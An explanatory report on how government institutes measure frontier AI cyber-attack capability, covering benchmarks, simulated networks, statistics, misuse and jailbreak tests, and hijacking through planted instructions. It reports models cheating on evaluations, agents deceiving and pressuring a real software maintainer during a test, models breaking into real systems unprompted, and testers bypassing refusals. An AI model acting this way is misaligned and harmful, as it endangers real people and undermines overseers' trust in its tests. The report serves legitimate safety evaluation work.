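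Lee and Brumley found that the test set-up can greatly affect results. In one version, the software nudged stalled models to submit what they had or keep going. With nudging, GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 flaws to eight, partly because more of its runs ended early in technical errors. CAISI used nudging in its July assessment of GLM-5.2, but it is unclear whether it did so for the later figure. Either way, GLM-5.2 scored well below Kimi K3, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking.

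ExploitBench came out in May 2026, so CAISI's earlier evaluations used other tests. CAISI used Cybench and another set of tasks called CVE-Bench in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025. GPT-5 scored highest on Cybench, with 73.5%.

### Cyber ranges

An exploit gets an attacker into one program on one machine, but a real attack usually involves many machines, and the attacker has to decide where to go next. UK AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a complete attack.

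The best known is "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 computers divided into four sections. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold in the network and a standard kit of hacking tools, and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this requires the model to scout the network, steal passwords, exploit flaws, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar programs function. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on the narrow tasks.

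UK AISI normally gives a model ten runs and reports the average number of steps it completed and the number of runs in which it finished. In the July assessment, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The average doesn't show whether any run finished, which matters because an attacker who can try ten times may need to succeed only once. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. From that single success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

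In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished it in six of ten runs and finished another range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs. Models generally got further with more tokens, and UK AISI thought they would probably have kept improving beyond the limit of 100 million. A failure within that limit is therefore weak evidence that a model could never complete the attack.

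The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. UK AISI needed a harder test, so it built several new ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on security.

The hardest is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The Last Ones contained a planted route through the network for the model to discover. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find weaknesses that the designers did not intend to leave. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced that two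 newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had succeeded in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth stopped by an unrelated technical fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A mistake in setting up the range gave the model a head start, and no security team was trying to stop it. Even so, the model that led on The Last Ones in July could not get through this network, and by December a newer one was getting through every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that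 the NCSC responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

### Putting different tests on one scale

CTF-Archive and ExploitBench are scored separately, and 40% on one is not equivalent to 40% on the other. To combine the scores, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. If two students each answer half the questions correctly but one had a harder exam, that student is probably better. The method estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together, based on which students answered which questions correctly. CAISI treats models as the students and test tasks as the questions.

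In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

**p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).**

If the model's ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ, its chance of success, p, is 50%. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ), so a given increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task. CAISI scales its ratings so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds by 10, as in chess ratings.

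A model that solves 20% of a set of equally difficult tasks has odds of success of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, or one success for every four failures. A model that scores 400 points higher has ten times those odds, 2.5, which gives a success rate of 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 71%, on the same tasks. The same 400 points would raise a success rate of 1% to about 9%, or one of 90% to about 99%.

The jump from 20% to 71% applies only if the tasks are about equally hard. Suppose half are easy and half are hard, and the weaker model solves 38% of the easy ones and 2% of the hard ones, for the same 20% average. A model rated 400 points higher would solve about 86% of the easy tasks and 17% of the hard ones. Its average would be only about 51%, because it has little room to improve on the easy tasks and still fails most of the hard ones.

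In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave that model a score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. The scores combine results on cyber tasks with results in software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 78% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 20% chance of solving.

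The method also lets CAISI compare models that didn't take all the same tests. CAISI can use its estimate of a model's ability to predict how the model would do on tasks it never attempted. It arrived at DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive this way. A model that attempts few tasks gets a less certain score. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests CAISI and UK AISI could run.

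A single scale for cyber capability can't show that one model is better than another at some tasks and worse at others. GPT-5.5, for example, did better than Mythos Preview at capture-the-flag but worse at building exploits. An agency that wants a model for one job, or fears one kind of attack, would do better to look at the separate results.

### Time horizons

UK AISI also combines results by estimating a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. That figure applies to tasks that resemble the institute's narrow cyber tasks, with 2.5 million tokens available for each.

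In November 2025, the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. A time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

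The trend is more reliable than the latest figures. When AISI recalculated the doubling time with any one model left out, it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI could tell that the model's time horizon was long, but had no tasks long enough to measure it. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

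The human times are also rough, because UK AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Different tasks are hard for people and for models, so a model with a one-hour time horizon may still fail at something an expert does in five minutes.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

How much an attacker gains by hijacking an agency's model depends partly on the capability they already have, which is roughly at least that of the best open-weight models. The table combines CAISI and UK AISI results for three Chinese open-weight models and some American closed models.

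| Model | Weights | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models in July 2026, average | Closed | Not reported | 76.2% | Step 28.5 |
| Mythos Preview (later version on The Last Ones) | Closed | 65.6% | 57.2% | Finished 6 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 70.5% | 40.7% | Finished 3 of 10 runs |
| Kimi K3 | Open | Not reported | 32% | Step 17; finished 1 of 10 runs |
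| GLM-5.2 | Open | 39.3% | 21.4% or 24% | Step 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 32% (estimated) | Not reported | Behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

A gap in scores is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly models improve, so both institutes also express the gap in time. On UK AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI used different tests and also judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, which makes the estimate more believable.

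Other estimates are a little longer. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but that figure covers all five fields it tested. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that a later open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

These lags are based on past models, and open-weight models may take longer to match an unusually large jump. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict when open-weight models will catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The evidence since then is mixed, as Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview first did but couldn't produce a complete exploit on ExploitBench. An attacker who relied on Kimi K3 in July would still have gained a great deal by hijacking one of the leading American models.

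Open-weight models are also cheap to run. A full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. UK AISI estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the extra attempts won't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

### Testing with safeguards off and on

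Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add separate filters that detect and block misuse. CAISI, which calls these filters "system-level" safeguards, switched them off for American closed models when it measured capability, and switched them on when it measured how easily someone could misuse a model.

CAISI tests models with their safety filters off because a refusal and a failure look the same in a score. With the filters on, a model that was very good at hacking but had strict filters would score as badly as one that couldn't hack at all. A developer may also relax the filters for a trusted customer, someone misusing the model may bypass them, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them. Testing with the filters off gives a better idea of what the model could do in any of these cases. It is also more useful to an agency that wants a model for security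 work, since filters meant to stop attackers may also block defenders from doing some of the same work.

The scores in the table therefore don't describe what a member of the public can get from GPT-5.5. They may still slightly understate what the models can do, because CAISI left the trained refusals in place. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused tasks, usually those that involved working out how a program functions from its compiled form. The testers got round the refusals by asking again.

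To measure availability to misusers, CAISI uses the closed models as the public gets them, with filters on. It runs open-weight models without adding any filters, since someone who downloads one would have none. It then gives the models two kinds of test. (Resistance to agent hijacking is a separate matter, with tests of its own.)

One test consists of 30 requests for help with activities such as planning an attack, writing an exploit, committing sabotage or evading security software. CAISI made the malicious purpose of each request explicit because many cyber tasks are dual-use, and a model may be right to help with an innocently worded request. CAISI uses other AI models to judge whether each answer fully complies. It also measures how much relevant detail each answer contains, because an answer can appear to comply without being useful. It then repeats the test with 30 published jailbreaks,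 which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, and reports the most effective one for each model.

GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, with or without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to make the model's answers less detailed, so a misuser who got past a refusal might still have gained little.

The other test uses ten ExploitBench tasks. CAISI gives the model the flaw and asks for an exploit without mentioning a malicious purpose, then counts the messages before the model refuses or a filter blocks it, up to a maximum of 300. GLM-5.2 never refused. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated network.

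GLM-5.2's two results are compatible because the model was responding to the user's stated purpose, which an attacker can leave out. It would be hard to train a model to do much better on wording alone, because a defender checking whether a flaw is serious might send the same request. A company that runs a closed model can also use information such as who the customer is and what else they have been doing, and can ban accounts that look suspicious, but nobody can do this for a model running on an attacker's own computers.

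The tests of open-weight models also give only a minimum for how easily people can misuse them. CAISI tried to get past GLM-5.2's refusals by rewording requests, but someone with the weights can alter the model to remove the refusals. An attacker who downloads GLM-5.2 can therefore expect at least the performance CAISI measured, whereas one using GPT-5.5 must first get past OpenAI's filters.

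## What a high test score shows about real attacks

By December 2026, OpenAI's best model could take over UK AISI's hardest simulated network every time it tried. This doesn't show that the model could break into a government department. The department's network may be harder or easier to attack than the simulated one, and a dozen runs give only a rough idea of how often an attack would work. The model also adds little to the danger if an attacker could manage the same break-in without it.

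### Where tests are easier than real attacks

Most cyber ranges have no defenders. When Mythos Preview first completed the range called The Last Ones, nobody was monitoring the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. If each of the range's 32 steps carried a 5% risk of discovery, an intruder would complete them all unnoticed only about 19% of the time.

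It is unclear how often a model would set off alarms in practice. UK AISI reported that when it had several models look for flaws in a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity. But the NCSC considers the AI hacking tools that criminals now use noisy and easy to detect, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

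The Last Ones also contained a planted attack route, and the model started with a foothold in the network. An attacker outside a government network must first gain a foothold and may then find no usable route to anything valuable.

Zero Energy is more realistic. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate sections for corporate, management and research computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and protective software on the machines. A model started on a connected computer, without a login for the network, and had to gain administrator control of the research section. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours. It ran experiments on the services it was attacking and built or repaired its own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. Constantin reports that the institute had spent five months building the network.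 Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Even so, Zero Energy had no security staff to respond to an alarm. The testers had turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they worked badly in the simulation. A mistaken router setting gave the models a head start by letting them pose as machines inside the network. This let them skip the outward-facing machines they were supposed to break into first, so their perfect record doesn't show how often they would have broken into those machines.

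Scores can also be too high because a model has seen the answers. People publish solutions to old hacking challenges, and these end up in training data. The best score on Cybench, the older set of 40 challenges, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, also keeps some challenges private. On the hardest of these, the success rate rose from nearly zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. Memorised answers can't easily explain that rise, although part of it came from better software around the models.

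Some models cheat without having seen the answers. They search for solutions online or attack the computer that runs the test. Every model UK AISI checked for this behaviour tried it at least some of the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI staff read transcripts before publishing capability scores and believe no successful cheating has inflated those scores. Cheating is a bigger concern when evaluators don't check for it.

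### Where tests understate a model

A limit on tokens lowers scores, but real attackers choose their own budgets. UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 solved five of the institute's six longest narrow tasks every time with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the sixth every time once the testers lifted the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a thousand such runs would cost less than many organisations pay a few security staff. UK AISI also noted that better software around the model, or a person steering it, could improve its results.

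A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. UK AISI built its Cooling Tower range to test attacks on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part, so the failure is not evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

A perfect test score shows only a model's minimum ability, because a much better model could score no higher. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench. That score doesn't mean the test covered everything an attacker needs. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that testers were measuring "the most bare bones fundamentals"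 and were far from knowing what a model could do in a real environment.

Irregular has tried to make a harder test, FrontierCyber, from real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are rough or that each category is small. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on another test, but it solved none of the challenges in FrontierCyber's top category, "Elite".

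Simulated networks may also lack weaknesses that real ones have. Zero Energy had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in a large organisation. Attackers often get in through users or old systems, so a neglected government network could be easier to breach than Zero Energy.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is in a test might hold back, which would make its score too low. It might instead be bolder than usual because it believes its targets are imaginary, so its behaviour would be a poor guide to what it would do to real ones.

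UK AISI ran into this problem in July 2026, in the test that led it to pause its riskiest cyber work. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges with internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

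The institute could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real, and called its evidence mixed. The agents may have thought the people they were deceiving were part of the exercise. If so, a model that believes it is in a test can still endanger real targets. A model may also hold back on a capability test, which is another reason to treat a failure as weak evidence that it lacks a skill.

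### What a few runs can establish

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one run out of ten. This gives an estimated success rate of 10%, but a model with a much higher or lower true rate could easily have had the same result. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with one success in ten runs.

The interval excludes any true rate, *p*, that would make one success in ten surprisingly high or surprisingly low, with a probability of 2.5% as the usual cut-off for each. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which equals 2.5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The chance of one success or none is (1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹, which equals 2.5% when *p* is about 45%. The interval is therefore 0.3% to 45%.

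The table applies the same method to other results.

| Result | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| Kimi K3, complete exploits on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 0% to 9% |

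The later version of Mythos Preview finished twice as often as the first, but these runs alone are weak evidence that it was better. If the two versions were equally good, chance would split their nine successes in 20 runs at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

Kimi K3 might still be able to complete an exploit, even though it failed on all 41 flaws. A model with a true success rate of 7% would fail on all 41 about one time in 20, and that rate might be enough for an attacker with a long list of unpatched flaws to try. All 41 flaws are in V8, so the 7% figure applies at most to similar flaws in V8.

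The uncertainty is even greater for an attacker who can keep trying. Ten more runs would have less than a 3% chance of producing at least one success if Kimi K3's true rate on The Last Ones were 0.3%, but would almost certainly produce one if it were 45%. The intervals also account only for chance variation between runs, not for differences between the simulated network and a real one, so running the same test a thousand times would not fix the problems described above.

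### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview's work on real software avoids some of these problems because nobody planted the flaws. Anthropic gave organisations early access to the model through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the model has found thousands of zero-days, which those organisations were reviewing, disclosing and fixing.

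The total is Anthropic's own count, and outsiders can't check the flaws that remain secret. They can check the examples Anthropic gave, which include a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system. The FreeBSD flaw let an outsider with no password take complete control of a machine that shared files over a network, and Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit for it by itself. Both systems' developers have since fixed the flaws.

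The rate at which companies are repairing their products provides more general evidence. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had received more than a thousand vulnerability patches in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne credited AI with speeding up this work. He did not say how much was due to Mythos.

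Glasswing is good evidence that a model can find serious flaws that people missed for decades. It is weaker evidence that a model can break into a network, because the partners could give the model source code and as much time as it needed, and nobody was trying to keep it out.

### Could smaller models find the same flaws?

The best-known sceptical argument is that Mythos Preview was not needed for this work. Fort tested that claim in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* for AISLE, which competes with Anthropic by running its own AI system for finding and patching flaws. Fort agreed that results like Anthropic's were real, but also gave eight small or cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function and some context, such as which part of the input came from the network. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

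The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model identified the whole chain of mistakes, while another, which had done well on FreeBSD, classified the code as robust. Fort concluded that no single model is best at all security work, and that the system around a model, which chooses what code to examine and checks the answers, matters more than the model.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many sceptics, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, cited AISLE's work. Fort acknowledged a limitation of the experiment, which is that someone had already found the right function for the models, while large programs can contain hundreds of thousands of files. A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw when given the repaired function. Fort tested six models three times each on the repaired code and got a false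 alarm in 12 of the 18 runs.

False alarms make a scanner much less useful, because serious flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. A model that raises a false alarm on only 1% of the sound functions will produce about 100 false reports along with the real one, and somebody has to check them all.

*Needles and haystacks*, by the code-scanning company Semgrep, describes a stricter test. Semgrep's researchers gave several models the whole file containing a flaw that Mythos had discovered, which they say was Anthropic's method. No model correctly identified the flaw. The models came closer when the researchers gave them only the faulty function, but they found the main problem reliably only when they also had a precise description of how the flaw worked. Semgrep says AISLE had supplied such a description. Fort's own account describes smaller hints,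 so the two companies disagree about how much help AISLE gave the models.

AISLE responded by releasing a simple scanner to the public. According to AISLE's *System Over Model*, the scanner searched for flaws without being told where to look and repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with the model that uses 3.6 billion weights at a time. It also found new flaws that FreeBSD's developers confirmed. By the autumn, AISLE was citing a ranking by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, that put it first in three of eight categories of AI-assisted discovery, ahead of Google and Anthropic. The ranking covers AISLE's whole operation, including its staff's expertise, and AISLE notes that Anthropic may have unpublished findings.

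The sceptics have a weaker case on exploits. The attack that Mythos Preview built for FreeBSD needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw left room for only about 304, so the model split them across 15 requests. None of Fort's models suggested this, although several suggested shorter attacks that Fort did not test. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that both Fort and another group of sceptics allowed that Mythos might be better at building exploits. The ExploitBench results, published a month later, supported that view.

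As of late 2026, AISLE has good evidence that cheap models in a well-designed system can find real and serious flaws. The public evidence doesn't show whether they would find as many flaws as Mythos in the same code for the same money. Mythos Preview was better than other models at building exploits in the spring, but others have since caught up. Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself.

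### Attacks that used AI

Attackers have used AI against real targets, mostly to do familiar things faster. In GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that became public in late 2025, a model helped with scouting, building exploits and handling data. People still chose the targets and checked the model's work. Irregular notes that the model sometimes reported vulnerabilities that didn't exist.

A more recent attack hit the European Commission, which detected the first signs on 22 October 2026. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier later confirmed what he called an "AI-generated cyber campaign". Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, cites a POLITICO report that the attackers used ARTEX, a free AI hacking platform. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days. The Commission took several services offline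 as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption. Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly.

The NCSC reported in November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Three weeks earlier, experts had not seen exploitation increase to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both observations can be true if attackers are using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that basic security measures would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

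Models have also broken into real systems without any attacker directing them to. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

This record shows that AI can help attackers get into poorly protected systems, including a government's, but it contains little evidence of AI defeating strong defences. Investigators can study only attacks that somebody noticed, so a skilled attacker who used a model without being detected might be missing from the record.

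### Marginal capability

In the attacks that the NCSC studied, AI agents used tools that a typical attacker could already get. This raises the question of how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do with other available tools (its marginal capability). One way to measure this is to compare how often attackers succeed with and without the model.

UK AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to test whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues recruited 157 participants, from novices to people with technical skills, and gave half of them access to AI models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three complete attacks, which involved breaking into networks and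 operating systems and finding and exploiting flaws.

AI made little clear difference to whether participants completed the attacks or how quickly. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without it. On the easiest one, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and five points higher among technical participants. Novices who finished were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The differences in speed and most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, so chance could have produced them. Safeguards also limited AI's help, as half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request.

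An effect may be large even if the result isn't statistically significant. Suppose 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and 48% of the first group finished, compared with 30% of the second. (The 18-point difference comes from the study, but the other figures are hypothetical.) The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 39 points, which includes zero, so a study of this size could miss an effect that would matter a great deal in the real world.

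The models also improved quickly. In June 2026, a month after RAND published the study, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

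The follow-up had no group of novices, so it doesn't measure how many novices could set up and use the agent. One model also built on another's progress on the same target, which saved it time and money. But nearly every participant who used a chatbot in the earlier study had failed at the harder attacks, and a few months later an agent could do them almost alone. The earlier study is therefore now mainly evidence about chatbots from 2025.

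It is also unclear who benefits most from AI help. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones, the opposite of RAND's tentative finding about novices. The uneven group sizes suggest that teams chose whether to use AI, in which case the teams that did may have differed in other ways. RAND avoided this problem by assigning people at random, but randomized trials have their own difficulties. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials and recommends standard sets of tasks and fixed versions of the testing software.

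RAND compared people with AI to people without it. An agency that fears someone will hijack its model needs to compare that model with an open-weight one, which the attacker could download instead. On The Last Ones, the later version of Mythos Preview finished 60% of its runs, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, finished 10%. Taking those rates at face value, an attacker who gets one try is 50 percentage points more likely to succeed with Mythos. With ten independent tries, the chance of at least one success is almost 100% with Mythos and about 65% with Kimi K3, so the difference falls to about 35 points, and with 50 tries it nearly disappears.

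The advantage a strong model gives an attacker therefore depends on the defenders. If they throw an intruder out after one failed attempt and close the way in, a model that usually succeeds the first time is much more useful than one that needs many tries. If nobody is watching the network, a cheap model that keeps trying may be nearly as dangerous.

### What a finding needs to specify

A claim that a model "could breach a government network" is too vague to test unless it specifies the attacker, the target, the attacker's starting access, the budget, and the model or tools the attacker would otherwise use. The table gives these details for GPT-6.2 Astra's result on Zero Energy and shows what a government agency would need to know about its own network.

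| Detail | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | What an agency would need |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The model alone, with its cyber safeguards off | A particular kind of attacker, such as a criminal or a foreign intelligence service, and how much they steer the model |
| Target | A small simulated network with no security staff | The agency's own systems, with their staff, old software and current patches |
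| Access | A connected computer with no login, plus the router mistake | Access from the internet, or whatever the agency's installed model can reach |
| Budget | Median of 73.1 million tokens and $168 per run | Total money and time, and how many tries the defenders would allow |
| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time | The best model the attacker could get elsewhere, tested on the same network |

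The biggest gap in the Zero Energy result is the lack of a comparison with other developers' models. UK AISI had not yet tested any of them on the range, so the result doesn't show how much more GPT-6.2 Astra would help an attacker who could download Kimi K3 instead.

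## How a model could be turned against its user, and how this is tested

The chance of a compromise depends on who can get at the model and how, which capability scores don't measure. The table lists six ways a model could be compromised.

| Route | Who could do it | Access they need | Could the agency detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking through planted instructions | Anyone who can get text in front of the agent | An email, shared document or web page that the agent will read | Often, if it records the agent's actions and somebody checks them |
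| Poisoned training data | Someone who writes or supplies the data, or an employee of the developer | The ability to add examples before training | Rarely, because the developer holds the data and the behaviour may need a trigger |
| Tampering with weights | An employee, a hosting company or an intruder; for open-weight models, anyone who uploads an altered copy | Permission to change the files | Yes, if the change came after the supplier recorded a fingerprint of the files |
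| A supplier's changes in a new version | The supplier, or someone who controls or has broken into it | The normal delivery channel | Open changes, by testing before installation; hidden ones, rarely |
| Theft or unauthorised access | Spies, criminals or insiders | A copy of the weights, or a login to the running model | Misuse of a login may show up in records; theft leaves the agency's own copy unchanged |
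| Unintended harmful behaviour | Nobody | None | Only if testing or monitoring happens to bring it out |

Evaluators can measure resistance to hijacking fairly well. The evidence on the other routes comes mostly from laboratory experiments and from accidents.

### Hijacking through planted instructions

Hijacking works because an agent receives its instructions and its working material as a single stream of text. This stream includes the developer's rules, the user's request and the email the user wants summarised, and the model can't reliably tell which words it should follow. An attacker can therefore hijack the agent by putting instructions in the email, without breaking into any system.

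CAISI measures resistance to this with a private test called HijackEval. The model works as an assistant in a simulated office, with tools for handling invented emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI plants an attacker's instructions in one of these, then checks whether the model carried out the attacker's task, fully or partly. With four attacker tasks and three places to plant the instructions, there are 12 combinations.

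For each combination, CAISI imitates an attacker who rehearses first. It tries 31 published attacks on a practice set of scenarios and picks the one that works best against that model. It then measures how often that attack works on a fresh set, because some of its success on the practice set was probably luck.

HijackEval also includes attacks adapted to the model. An automated system proposes an attack, tests it and keeps searching for a stronger one. CAISI ran this search five times per model, using one attacker task and one entry point.

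None of the published attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, in CAISI's July 2026 assessment. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of the adapted attacks than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, but fewer than the American closed models. As in its misuse tests, CAISI left the closed models' filters on and added none to GLM-5.2, so some of the closed models' advantage may come from their filters.

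CAISI had found a much larger gap in September 2025, when it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running the American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts in one set of tests, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

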